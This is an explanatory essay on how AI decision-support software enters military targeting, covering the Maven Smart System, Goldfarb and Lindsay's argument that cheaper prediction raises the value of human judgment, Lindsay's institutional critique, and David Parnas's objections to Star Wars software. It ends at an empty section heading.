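# Human judgment and institutions in the military use of AI

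## How AI enters military decisions and where people decide

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort surveillance footage, pick out possible targets, rank them, match weapons to them and assess the damage after a strike. Most of this software gives a person information or a recommendation rather than firing a weapon itself, and the person decides whether to act. The United States, Israel, Ukraine and China have all adopted or tested such systems. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces the American case from a first, rather unsuccessful Army trial in August 2020 to early 2026, when every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or field of war) had licences for one such system.

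Officials say that people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, wrote in March 2026, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." He added that AI tools can do in seconds work that took hours or days. Both statements may be true, but a final decision follows a series of earlier ones, which determine how much is left to decide.

The law of war sets some of the decisions people must make. Anyone who plans or carries out an attack has three duties. Distinction means directing attacks only at military objectives, never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality means not attacking when the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions means taking feasible steps to check the target and reduce harm to civilians,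 and calling off the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful.

### One target through the cycle

Militaries organize this work as a targeting cycle, which runs from setting objectives through finding, checking and approving a target to striking it and assessing the result. Versions differ between armed forces. The American version, set out in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, which may overlap or run out of order.

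Suppose an enemy is firing rockets at two river bridges and may be keeping the rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a nearby town. A grain merchant used the warehouse until last year, and a block of flats stands 90 metres away.

The cycle starts with the commander's objectives. The president and the defense secretary give guidance, intelligence staff assess the enemy, and the joint force commander (the officer in charge of all the services' forces in an operation) turns this into an aim, such as stopping enemy rocket fire within a week. The commander also sets priorities, defines the criteria for identifying targets, and decides who else may approve targets. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) describes AI support for this phase as more an aspiration than a reality, though computer wargames may influence a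 commander's aims indirectly.

AI has a much larger role in the next stage, target development. The evidence about the warehouse includes satellite images, drone video, intercepted calls and an old database entry listing it as a "grain store". Image-recognition software can mark the trucks at the loading bay and estimate how likely each is to be a military vehicle. Other software can connect those trucks with last night's launch site and move the warehouse up a list of possible targets. An analyst then has to judge what the building is used for.

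Two checks follow, the first of which is optional. Intelligence agencies may vet the warehouse to review whether the analyst has understood its function and whether civilians also use it. Their answer does not bind the commander. The manual advises against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and leave too little time for the risky cases. A validation board or similar body then checks the warehouse against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (a commander's or government's orders on when, where and against whom forces may fire). If the warehouse passes, it goes on a target list, perhaps with restrictions on how to attack it. Hospitals, schools and religious sites belong on a separate no-strike list, which staff have to keep up to date.

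In the capabilities analysis, staff work out what would destroy the warehouse and what else the explosion would reach. They need the building's size and construction, performance data for the weapons, and an idea of who is in the flats at different hours. Computer models supply many of the numbers, and AI may help by mapping what surrounds the target. Suppose the estimate is six civilian deaths by day and one at night. Trained and certified staff produce this collateral damage estimate, but under the manual the decision may not rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". A person has to judge whether one expected death is excessive for destroying a store of rockets, and whether six would be. If the expected harm exceeds the limit for that theatre of war, the decision moves up to the defense secretary or the president.

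The commander usually rules on a whole list of targets at once. Planners assign aircraft and munitions to the targets and present the plan, and the commander approves the draft list, rejects it or approves it with changes. According to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, the American air planning cycle routinely handles hundreds of targets at a time and takes 72 hours from guidance to the start of execution, with much of the target coordination done in Excel and PowerPoint. They want AI to take over the scheduling of aircraft and missions, which they compare to the way delivery companies route parcels, but they do not think it can replace mission planners' judgment.

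The order then goes to another group of people, the unit planners and aircrew who carry out the strike. Someone must confirm that the warehouse is still in use and still worth hitting. Software can follow the trucks in live video or raise an alert. If the drone video now shows families carrying sacks out of the building, and it becomes apparent that the building is no longer a military objective, the attackers must cancel or suspend the strike.

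If the rockets had appeared without warning at a place that was not on any list, staff would have used dynamic targeting, a compressed sequence for targets that cannot wait for the next plan. The same general standards apply, though the manual accepts that staff may know less about such a target before they strike it.

After an attack, analysts compare new images of the target with earlier ones, using software to flag differences. They estimate the damage and any civilian harm, then recommend whether to attack again. Their findings go to the commander and inform the next round of targeting.

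Perhaps a dozen people and offices made some part of this decision, and software could have shaped what most of them saw. By the time an officer gives the last approval, others have already labelled the building, ranked it and matched it with a weapon.

### Systems that advise and systems that fire

All the software in the warehouse example is decision support. A decision-support system analyzes information and recommends targets or courses of action to a person, but doesn't fire anything itself. Blanchard and Bruun list three functions of these systems: describing (these are trucks), predicting (they will move tonight) and recommending (strike the warehouse first). A given system may have only one of them. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some people count landmines as autonomous weapons. Autonomous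 weapons operate only during execution, while decision support is used in most of the cycle.

An autonomous weapon that mistakes a grain lorry for a rocket truck will attack the lorry unless something stops it. The same mistake by a decision-support system causes harm only if a person believes the output and acts on it.

Militaries have used decision-support software since the 1970s. Early versions followed rules written by hand, while newer ones learn patterns from data. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue for dropping the term "AI" from these debates as far as possible, because an objection to one type of system often doesn't apply to another. They have a point, since the worry about machines that kill on their own doesn't apply to a program that counts trucks, though that program can fail in other ways.

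The human role also varies, and the simplest way to tell the versions apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. No strike occurs if a person must approve each one (a human "in the loop"), but the strike goes ahead if the person can only interrupt it (a human "on the loop"). A lost radio link or a lack of time therefore tends to prevent a strike in the first case and allow it in the second.

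The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which the operator decides whether to engage each target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that a system's category can depend more on its settings, the rules of engagement and the command arrangements around it than on its hardware.

Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, argue against assuming that decision support is the safe category. Drawing on reports of Israeli practice in Gaza, they find that such systems are increasingly involved in identifying, selecting and nominating targets, which can constrain or even exclude meaningful human involvement. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the systems help the person.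 Blanchard and Bruun call the person in the bad case a "passive approver". An officer who approves whatever appears on the screen can withhold consent but in practice adds little more than a supervisor who never interrupts. These arguments concern what can happen, and Nadibaidze and colleagues say that the result depends on the setting and on how people use the system there.

### The Maven Smart System

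The Maven Smart System is the flagship AI software platform of the Pentagon (the US defense department, which the administration has called the Department of War since 2025). It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 when its drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. The data company Palantir is the main contractor. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

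At Central Command in 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources, and industry sources have told CSIS that the number has since risen considerably. Sources for systems like this include drone video, radar, intercepted signals, documents and the positions of friendly forces. Image-recognition models find possible targets in the video and satellite feeds, and each appears in a yellow box on the user's screen. The user can select a target and see which aircraft or other weapons are near enough to strike it, with the time, distance and fuel each would need. A recommendation algorithm ranks the options. When a person approves a strike, Maven can send the target data and the order to fire directly to an artillery unit, and the user can watch the result in the same program.

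Analysts also use language models, which answer questions put in ordinary English, suggest courses of action and look for patterns across thousands of detections. An unnamed official told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. That is one insider's estimate of speed, and it doesn't measure accuracy.

Maven has spread quickly. It reportedly had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) cites a Pentagon official's remarks that put the figure above 100,000 by September 2026. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the department's AI chief as saying that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps opened it to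 all its commands in October.

In the most often quoted finding about Maven, *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with roughly 20 people in its targeting cell, could match the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had more than 2,000. Many experts regard the 2003 cell as the most efficient in American history. Probasco's team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched a development exercise in June 2023. The corps had refined Maven through exercises that progressed from simple simulations to live fire at practice targets.

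The comparison between twenty people using Maven and a staff of 2,000 is good evidence about labour in exercises, but much weaker evidence about care in combat. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, recalls spending 97 percent of the time getting the data together and 3 percent analyzing it. If that is even roughly right, most of the labour saved was clerical, and the Army lost little judgment. But people on a large staff also notice each other's mistakes, and a comparison of output does not show whether twenty people notice as many. The corps' commander measured progress by the efficiency of targeting. Probasco, whose subject was how the Army built Maven, left out operational detail because the system was in use.

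Army leaders hoped to go further, to a thousand decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and the ones they dismiss. That is one decision every 3.6 seconds. If 20 people split the decisions evenly, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

CSIS argues that Maven can speed up targeting "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality" because users can check the labels that the AI applies. But being able to check a label does not guarantee that anyone checks it well. Combat has not settled the question either. The United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its 2026 war with Iran, and *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, says the extent of human oversight there is unclear.

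### Three meanings of "central"

When officials say that human judgment stays central, they could mean any of three things.

The weakest form of human involvement is presence, which means that a person must approve a strike before it goes ahead. Cooper's statement promises at least this much. Presence is fairly easy to verify because a log records who approved the strike and when.

A stronger claim is that the person has influence, meaning that their judgment changes outcomes. Some strikes don't happen, or happen at night or with a smaller bomb, because somebody thought about them. A test of this claim would measure how often reviewers reject recommendations and whether they reject the right ones. Human Rights Watch (2026) argues that decision support can degrade the judgment needed to comply with the law, because people trust machines too much and nobody can inspect how the software works.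 If so, people could be present at every strike and still have very little influence.

The remaining meaning concerns institutions, the shared rules, roles and procedures an organization uses to decide what it does and who answers for it. In this sense, people are central if an accountable institution sets the terms on which the software runs, including the acceptable level of expected harm, the no-strike list and who has the authority to approve.

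Human presence, human influence and institutional control do not always occur together. An officer who would approve anything is present but has no influence. A Patriot battery in auto-fire mode can be under institutional control, with strict orders about where and when it may engage and a named commander who answers for the result, even though nobody approves each shot. A sharp analyst might influence a decision by spotting the grain sacks in the drone video, but if no procedure required anyone to look, that influence depends on luck. For the warehouse, the institutional questions are who set the limit on expected deaths, who was responsible for correcting the database entry, and who has to explain the strike if the building turns out to have held grain.

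## Why cheaper prediction raises the value of human judgment

Avi Goldfarb, an economist, and Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, argue that AI makes people more important in war. Their argument rests on the economics of technology, not on any promise to keep humans in charge. When a machine makes one part of a task easier, the other parts usually become more valuable. They made the case in *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), an essay for the Brookings Institution, and developed it in *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), an article in the journal *International Security*. If Goldfarb and Lindsay are right, armed forces that adopt AI will need human judgment more than before, though it is less clear that they will get it.

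### A decision in four parts

Goldfarb and Lindsay divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. The scheme comes from business economics, and *The Simple Economics of Machine Intelligence* (2016) illustrates it with a visit to the doctor. X-rays and blood tests are data. The diagnosis and the forecast of how each treatment would turn out are prediction. Weighing the treatments given the patient's age, family and feelings about risk is judgment, and giving the treatment is action. In the warehouse case, the drone video is data, the 85 percent chance that the building holds rockets is a prediction, the view that six civilian deaths would be too many is a judgment, and dropping the bomb is the action. Soldiers know much the same sequence as the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act).

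Judgment here means only deciding which outcomes matter and how much. Most soldiers would say that an analyst who can tell a rocket truck from a grain lorry at a glance has good judgment, but under this definition she is good at prediction. A lot of military skill therefore counts as prediction, which machines are making easier.

The next premise is that machine learning makes only prediction cheaper, where prediction means filling in missing information from available data. In 2020 Goldfarb and Lindsay classed image recognition, translation, route planning and winning at the board game Go as prediction. Software could improve at all of these without understanding why an answer mattered. They thought the highest act of judgment was setting a mission's objectives and limits, including the rules of engagement, and that AI would be of little help with it.

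The last premise concerns complements, things that become more valuable when another thing becomes cheaper. Cheaper bread, for example, raises demand for butter. *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, the authors' summary for general readers in The National Interest, adds the example of cars, which replaced horse-carts and created work for people who could build roads and repair engines. Prediction is useless without data and someone to decide what to do with the answer, so data and judgment should gain value as prediction gets cheaper.

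They also appeal to history. Industrial machines took over movement and firepower, and digital sensors later took over much of the observation. Each change created new work elsewhere. For example, guided weapons let smaller forces hit targets precisely, but those forces then needed more complex command arrangements. The pattern is plausible, though they only sketch it and provide no measurements.

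### How values change a target list

A small calculation shows what judgment contributes. Suppose that hitting a real military target is worth B, hitting a civilian building costs C, and holding fire is worth zero either way. If software gives a probability p that a building is military, the expected value of striking it is

pB − (1 − p)C

and this is above zero only when

p > C/(B + C).

The software supplies p, but B and C must come from another source. If B is 1 and C is 9, so that hitting a civilian building is nine times as bad as hitting a real target is good, the threshold is 9/10, or 0.90. If C is 3 instead, the threshold falls to 3/4, or 0.75.

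The two thresholds produce very different target lists from the same predictions. Suppose a model has scored 1,000 buildings and its probabilities are accurate, so that 80 percent of the buildings it scores at 80 percent are military. It scores 40 buildings at 95 percent, 60 at 85 percent, 100 at 80 percent, and the rest below 75 percent. With a threshold of 90 percent, the target list has 40 buildings, of which about 2 will be civilian. With a threshold of 75 percent, it has 200, of which about 31 will be civilian. Lowering the threshold makes the list five times as long and the expected number of mistakes about fifteen times as high, without any change to the model or to what anyone knows about the buildings.

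The threshold depends only on the ratio of C to B. A commander who decides that rocket stores are three times as valuable as before, and leaves C at 9, also lowers the threshold from 0.90 to 0.75. So a rule can become looser without anyone feeling they care less about civilians.

Judgment gains value as prediction gets easier, because more depends on getting C right when a machine can score more buildings. In the same example, if 9 is the right value for C, the short list is worth +20 (in units of one real target hit) and the long list is worth −110, so setting C too low makes the result worse by 130. Analysts working by hand might have scored only 100 buildings. With the same mix of scores, the same error would have made their result worse by 13.

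Goldfarb and Lindsay call AI's overall effect on decision-making "indeterminate" in a passage of their 2022 article reprinted on the website OODA Loop. They expect organizations to make more predictions, but not necessarily to perform better. The long list is an example, because it uses an accurate model but does worse than striking nothing.

The formula simplifies real targeting. It treats holding fire as worth zero, which is rarely exactly right, and ignores the chance that another hour of drone video may change p. It also leaves out harm to people who live near a real target. If a strike would do them harm H whether or not the building is military, the threshold becomes (C + H)/(B + C). With B at 1, C at 9 and H at 0.5, it rises to 0.95. Once H exceeds B, no probability is high enough to justify a strike. An officer who is certain the warehouse is military but won't bomb it because of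 the flats next door is in roughly this position.

Few commanders would put a number on the harm of destroying a civilian home, and the law of war doesn't give them one. But a commander who consistently strikes at 90 percent and holds fire just below it is acting as if C were nine times B.

### Which tasks suit machines

Goldfarb and Lindsay argue that how far a machine can take over a task depends on how much good data there is and how hard the judgment is. Their table gives a military example for each combination of the two.

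| | Plentiful data | Sparse data |
|---|---|---|
| **Defined judgment** | Automation advantage: logistics and administration | Automation risk: targeting error |
| **Difficult judgment** | Human-machine teaming: intelligence and planning | Human advantage: strategy and command |

AI is well suited to logistics because peacetime bureaucracies have already produced orderly records and clear goals, which strategy and command lack. Intelligence and planning have plenty of data, but people have to notice when a change in the mission or the surroundings has made it irrelevant. A clear instruction is dangerous when the data is poor. An autonomous weapon programmed to destroy rocket trucks, but with few reliable images of them, may follow its instructions and still fire on civilians or friendly troops.

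A single target can involve several of these combinations. Armies have plenty of pictures of trucks, but much less evidence about who sleeps in a particular block of flats. A judgment can also be defined without being right. A headquarters can put a hard judgment in the top row by fixing a number, such as a limit on expected deaths, and telling everyone to apply it. The task then looks ready for automation, although the moral question is as hard as before.

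The table is also a guide to where AI will work well, but armed forces don't always use AI in those areas. OODA Loop quotes Lindsay as saying that attention should go to "personnel systems, administration, logistics, and repairs", but the Pentagon used Maven for targeting.

### Central rules and junior officers

Cheaper prediction can move decisions up or down the chain of command. It moves them up when someone can specify the judgment in advance. For example, if a general sets the threshold at 0.90 and the software applies it to every building in the theatre, one judgment settles thousands of cases. Goldfarb and Lindsay expect this to tempt organizations to concentrate decisions at the top.

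When cases differ too much for a rule, the people closest to the facts have to make a new decision for each prediction, so more predictions mean more decisions. In medicine, some diagnoses lead to a standard treatment, but the right treatment for diabetes or depression varies a good deal between patients. In the warehouse example, a lieutenant who knows that the town holds its market on Thursdays can take account of a fact that headquarters couldn't have written into a rule.

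Goldfarb and Lindsay think war mostly resembles the second kind. They borrow the term "strategic corporal" from the Marine general Charles Krulak, who argued in 1999 that small decisions by junior troops can have large political effects. AI lets these troops do more, which makes their mistakes more serious. Goldfarb and Lindsay say the corporal must judge whether the data behind a prediction is reliable, decide whether acting on it serves the mission, and be able to reprogram the system when something unforeseen happens. Language models that write code have since made reprogramming easier, but not the other two tasks.

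Six years later, Goldfarb was less inclined to choose between centralization and decentralization. Asked in a May 2026 podcast interview, Justified Posteriors' *Avi Goldfarb on Prediction Machines*, which of the two AI would bring to decision-making in the economy, he answered "Yes," meaning both. He expects some people to gain enormous power by applying their own judgment at scale, while others become able to do things they couldn't do before.

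He also pointed to the sellers of AI systems, whom the 2020 essay barely discusses. An organization that buys an AI system hands over part of its judgment to the seller, whose choices about what the system should produce are already built in. He advises companies to decide what matters to them before they meet a vendor, or the vendor will persuade them to want what it sells. In a military, a contractor's default ranking may determine which buildings an officer sees first. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2026) goes further in *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, arguing that whoever controls the data, computing power, expertise and energy determines what AI systems optimize for. His claim may be too strong for a government that has its own data and can cancel contracts. Still, the human judgment that has gained value may be the seller's rather than the military's.

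### More complicated armies and enemies who adapt

Goldfarb and Lindsay draw two predictions about war from their argument.

They expect armed forces that rely on AI to become more complex. People have to collect and clean data, connect systems, keep software working and reconcile the priorities of different units, agencies and allies. Each person added to a decision may also be able to block it. Civilian leaders get drawn into tactical details and junior soldiers into politics, and responsibility may be divided among so many people that nobody holds it. All of this could delay decisions rather than lead to war at machine speed.

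The American experience so far supports this only in part. The small Army cell that used Maven matched a far larger staff in exercises, which looks like simplification. But Maven also depends on an outside contractor, many data sources and many users, who need some shared understanding of what its labels mean. Some of the complexity has probably moved from the targeting cell to the organizations that supply it. Lindsay paid more attention to these organizations in later work, including *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (2023).

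They also predict that enemies will attack data and judgment, because an AI-enabled force depends on both. As an example of an attack on data, suppose 100 buildings show the pattern of truck traffic that a model associates with rocket stores, and 95 of them are rocket stores. The enemy learns the pattern, moves out of 60 of the 95 stores and lets civilian hauliers move in. Now only 35 of the 100 buildings are military, but the model, trained before the change, still gives each one a probability p of 0.95. A threshold of 0.90 offers no protection, since it works only if p is accurate.

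The economist Andrea Prat describes the same problem in banking in *Comment on "Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity"* (2019). Fraudsters study a bank's detection software and change how they apply for credit, so the data that trained the software no longer describes them. The bank can't fix this just by collecting more old data and has to reason about how people will respond to its next move. An enemy commander has far stronger reasons than a fraudster to study an opponent's software and adapt to it.

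An attack on judgment targets B and C instead. An enemy can move rockets under an occupied block of flats, so that its opponent must decide whether to strike. Sensor data cannot settle that choice, and allies may disagree about it. The enemy can also spread disinformation about past strikes, or dispute the rules its opponent cites to justify using force. Goldfarb and Lindsay conclude that wars between AI-enabled forces could drag on, with unclear results and recurring crises of legitimacy.

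They concede that attacks on political will are as old as war, and they support their claim that AI will make such attacks more common with reasoning rather than data. In an early assessment of the war in Ukraine, published in The National Interest in 2022, they found that AI was helping Ukraine hold out, mainly through intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and commercial logistics, and so was prolonging the war rather than speeding it up. That finding doesn't settle whether their claim is right, because many other things helped Ukraine hold out and they did not try to isolate AI's contribution.

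Moving rockets under flats works only against an opponent who places a high value on the lives of the people inside. A force can escape the dilemma by lowering that value, C, and its software will work as before. The enemy's strategy therefore adds to any pressure from the fighting to loosen the threshold.

### Whether the judgment will be there

The economic model behind the argument supports a more qualified claim than "cheaper prediction raises the value of judgment". *Prediction, Judgment, and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2019) models a person who chooses between a safe action with a known payoff and a risky one that may turn out well or badly in each of two situations. The person uses prediction to learn which situation they are in, and judgment, which takes time, to work out whether the risky action is right in that situation. For example, a bank deciding whether to approve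 a card payment has to predict how likely the payment is to be fraudulent and judge how bad it would be to insult an honest customer compared with paying a thief.

In this model, prediction helps judgment by ruling out cases that people would otherwise have to think through. If the software has established that families use the warehouse, the staff don't have to work out what they would do if it were purely military.

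How much this helps depends on how quickly people can reach a judgment. Take a safe action worth 6, a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 in each situation, and two equally likely situations. Score the quality of judgment from 0 to 1, where 1 means an immediate answer and lower scores mean longer delays. With these numbers, the model gives the following results:

- Below 0.75, nobody stops to think, even if prediction is perfect, because the answer would come too late to be worth having.
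- Between 0.75 and about 0.94, better prediction raises the return to better judgment, as Goldfarb and Lindsay's argument requires.
- Above about 0.94, better judgment lowers the return to prediction. People this quick would have thought through both situations anyway, so prediction saves them less.

War can easily push people below the lower limit, because the questions are hard and time is short. In the model, people who don't stop to think take the safe action. That assumption is reasonable for a doctor who can order another test. But in a targeting cell with a recommendation already on the screen, the easiest action may be to approve it, and then skipping the judgment means more strikes rather than fewer.

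The comparison with butter also has a weakness. When demand for butter rises, buyers pay more and dairies make more of it. Armies have no such market for judgment. Experienced officers take years to train, and if a headquarters sets C too low, most of the harm falls on the people inside the buildings. An army that doesn't bear the full harm of its bad judgment has too little reason to invest in good judgment, even when good judgment has become more valuable.

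In the summary of their 2022 article, Goldfarb and Lindsay warn that good data and clear judgment may be missing in war. They argue that armed forces will need both, but they don't claim that armed forces will have them.

Goldfarb's later work suggests how the supply of human judgment might grow. In the interview, he describes jobs as bundles of interdependent tasks. When a machine takes over some of them, workers can give more attention to the rest and get better at them. Doctors, for example, might spend more time with patients once software handles diagnosis. Drew Cukor recalls that getting the data together took up nearly all the time spent on drone analysis. If so, automating that step could free up a great deal of analysts' time.

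But AI frees people to use their judgment only if the organization lets them keep the time it saves. The Army hopes to make a thousand targeting decisions an hour, which suggests that it would use the saved time for more decisions. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* says that AI would let people concentrate on higher-level choices, such as compliance with the law of war, "in a perfect world". They may instead leave more of the thinking to the machine. Experiments can test whether officers use their judgment, as *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) does with cadets at the US Military Academy.

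### When machines learn the judgments

The more fundamental objection is that machine learning can make judgment easier to obtain, as well as prediction, because people's choices reveal their values and machines can learn from those choices. If a commander approves targets only at a probability of 0.90 or higher, the implied ratio of C to B is 0.90/0.10, or 9. If the cut-off is 0.75, the ratio is 3. With enough logged decisions, software could estimate the ratio separately for schools, bridges and warehouses, then predict the commander's judgment about the next one.

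Agrawal and colleagues suggested that as people exercise judgment in more cases, firms will have the chance to study those judgments and program them. In their account, machines handle the most common situations because people already know what to do in them. Machines may also handle the rarest situations, because nobody knows what to do in them and a fixed default will do, which would leave the cases in between to human judgment.

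Prat was more confident that judgment would stay beyond the reach of machines, and wrote that it "cannot be solved through the analysis of big data". In his example of university admissions, software can predict an applicant's grades, but the university cannot learn from any dataset how grades relate to its long-term purpose. He also warned that a goal that is easy to measure gives people a strong incentive but may have little to do with what the organization wants, while a goal closer to its real purpose is hard to measure. A military staff faces the same trade-off, since it can count the targets it destroys far more easily than it can tell whether the strikes are ending the rocket fire.

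Goldfarb has since softened his position. He told Justified Posteriors that he had not anticipated how quickly language and coding would become prediction problems, and he accepts that with enough data a machine can learn to predict judgment too. That matters for systems like Maven, where language models already suggest courses of action. A suggestion to strike the warehouse tonight rather than tomorrow includes some weighing of outcomes, even if nobody decided how much each outcome should count.

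He replies that people then "move up the stack" to judgments the machine hasn't learned. He doesn't expect them to run out of these soon, because there may never be enough data on some choices, people's values change, many of their goals are implicit, and nobody can observe what would have happened if a decision had gone the other way. Someone also has to decide what to do when the machine is wrong, and whether a task requires it to be right 99.99 percent of the time or 99.9999 percent.

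These limits apply fairly strongly to war. Each war differs from the last, and a government's tolerance for civilian deaths can change within days of an attack. Logs of past decisions can't show what would have happened if the commander had held fire, or whether an approval was careful or hasty. Software trained on them would learn what officers did under pressure, including decisions they would later be ashamed of.

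The reply is much more convincing as a claim that some human judgment will remain than as a claim about how many people will exercise it. Goldfarb himself says that a few model builders could gain extraordinary power because AI "scales their judgment". A general who sets one threshold for a whole theatre is in a similar position. The model builders and the general could make very consequential judgments while the officer who approves each strike makes almost none. The idea that human judgment will move to higher-level decisions also assumes that people will still define the machine's task, which *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) disputes for AI agents that take over initiative and interpretation.

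## The institutions that military AI depends on

Goldfarb and Lindsay treat good data and clear judgment as things an armed force may or may not have. In *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, Lindsay concludes that both come from institutions, and that war tends to break those institutions down. His doubts about ambitious military AI therefore depend fairly little on how capable the software is.

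### Why AI works in business

Lindsay uses a ride-hailing service as one example. Its software can choose routes and bill passengers because the company has standardized maps and records of many earlier trips. The company has also decided what it wants from each trip. It leaves the driver to keep the passenger safe and cope with crowded streets. The company relies on banks to honour card payments and on courts to enforce contracts.

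Commercial AI depends on standardized data, agreed goals and enforceable rules. People tend to notice the data and overlook the work of producing it, which includes setting common formats and agreeing on who may use the records, who checks them and who maintains them. Agreeing on goals also takes work, because an organization needs ways to collect opinions, settle disputes and teach new members what it values.

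War undermines the conditions that AI depends on. Wars are rare, and enemies hide and bluff, so the data is poor. Military services disagree about doctrine, and political factions disagree about war aims. No court or police force can make the warring sides keep their agreements.

Lindsay adds an argument from research on the causes of war. Both sides lose something by fighting, so two governments that agreed about who would win, and about how much each cared about the dispute, would normally make a deal instead. If they fight, at least one of them has probably misread the other. Armed forces therefore turn to prediction software just after human prediction has failed. This is a good reason to distrust software that forecasts what an enemy government will do, but a much weaker reason to distrust software that looks for trucks, because political misjudgments don't make trucks harder to recognize.

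### Rocket stores and truck brakes

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out eight conditions that make a task suitable for machine learning. Lindsay checks whether war meets all eight. Five matter most for software that scores buildings, such as the warehouse near the two bridges, on whether they might hold rockets. Software that predicts when army trucks will need new brakes is a useful comparison.

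Machine learning needs many examples with known answers. Army mechanics produce such examples for vehicle brakes every day because they log each repair. For a building that may hold rockets, the answer is known only if someone has entered it or seen good evidence of what was inside. A force can stage examples on a training range, but those will show how its own soldiers store rockets rather than how an enemy does.

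The software's developers also need clear feedback. A mechanic who takes off the wheel learns whether the software's prediction was right. After a strike on the warehouse, analysts may be unable to tell from the rubble what it held, and if the commander holds fire, they may never find out. Lindsay observes that military organizations tend to fall back on measuring their own performance.

The pattern should not change quickly. Brakes wear out in much the same way from year to year, but an enemy who loses three warehouses will start using barns instead. Lindsay points out the irony that if AI speeds up war, as many people expect, the patterns it has learned will go out of date sooner.

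Commanders accept that some bombs will miss, so tolerance for error seems to be the condition that is best met in war. Lindsay says this tolerance varies and is lower for hostage rescues and nuclear operations. The consequences of a false alarm can range from an hour lost in the workshop, if it concerns brakes, to civilian deaths, if it concerns rockets.

Finally, the task should not require a detailed explanation of the software's output. A mechanic can check the brakes on a flagged truck without knowing why the software flagged it. But a commander who bombs a warehouse may have to justify the strike to a superior, an investigator or a court martial, and a score of 95 percent from the software is a poor justification on its own.

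Another of the eight conditions is that the task doesn't require long chains of reasoning that depend on background knowledge or common sense. This condition is dated, because language models now do many tasks that require such reasoning. A current model might well infer from the sacks in the drone video that families are collecting grain. But better reasoning can't establish what was in the buildings nobody entered, or stop the enemy from changing its behavior.

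### Parnas and the missile shield

Lindsay's main historical case comes from missile defense. In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". The resulting research program, the Strategic Defense Initiative, became known as Star Wars. Its computers would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys and direct weapons at them, all within minutes.

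The computer scientist David Parnas sat on a panel advising on this software and resigned in June 1985. The New York Times reported that the job paid $1,000 a day (Mohr, 1985, *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible*). Parnas gave his reasons in eight short essays (Parnas, 1985, *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*). He had no objection to military work in general and had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

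He started from a general weakness of software. An engineer who has tested a beam with loads of 10 and 20 tonnes can be fairly confident about 15, because small changes in the load have small effects. Programmers can't make the same inference, because one changed condition can send a program down a different path. They also can't test every combination of conditions. A program with just 60 independent yes-or-no conditions has about a billion billion combinations, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take some 36,000 years. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, testing a program, releasing it, and repairing it as users find faults.

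Missile defense left almost no room for trial and error. Programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change on the day of the attack. Nobody could test the whole system under realistic conditions, because that would take a nuclear war. Parnas described how the Navy flew programmers to ships by helicopter, and how trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls, but a war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for such repairs. He concluded that nobody could ever be confident the system would work, though not that it would fail. *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, published in Scientific American in December 1985, also warned that reliable software for the job might be impossible.

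Part of Parnas's case depended on the software of the 1980s. He most distrusted rule-based AI, for which programmers asked experts for their rules of thumb and coded them. He found such rules inconsistent and incomplete, but machine learning doesn't need them. He wrote that the mathematical proofs of correctness he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and researchers have since proved much larger programs correct. He blamed many errors on how much programmers have to remember, and they now have AI tools that write and check code.

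His main objections do not depend on the technology of the time. A proof shows that a program meets its specification, but if the specification describes the wrong decoys, the program will still target decoys. A learning system would need examples of enemy warheads among enemy decoys, and nobody is likely to have reliable ones before the attack. An AI tool might now write a repair within half an hour, but operators would have to trust the repair without a realistic test.

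Parnas also judged the software by a very high standard, because one missed warhead could destroy a city. Less ambitious systems can be useful even if they miss some of their targets. Engineers can study how an air-defence battery performed in one attack and improve its software before the next. Maven has even more room for trial and error, since soldiers refined it over years of exercises and contractors can work on it during a war. Only the objection that the enemy can change still applies to Maven in full.

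Parnas's last complaint was about the organization running the program. People had told him that they knew the software could not be built, but that the project should continue because it might pay for some good research. Lindsay sees similar incentives today for military services and contractors, which gain by overselling AI and playing down the human work it depends on.

### Where war is already bureaucratic

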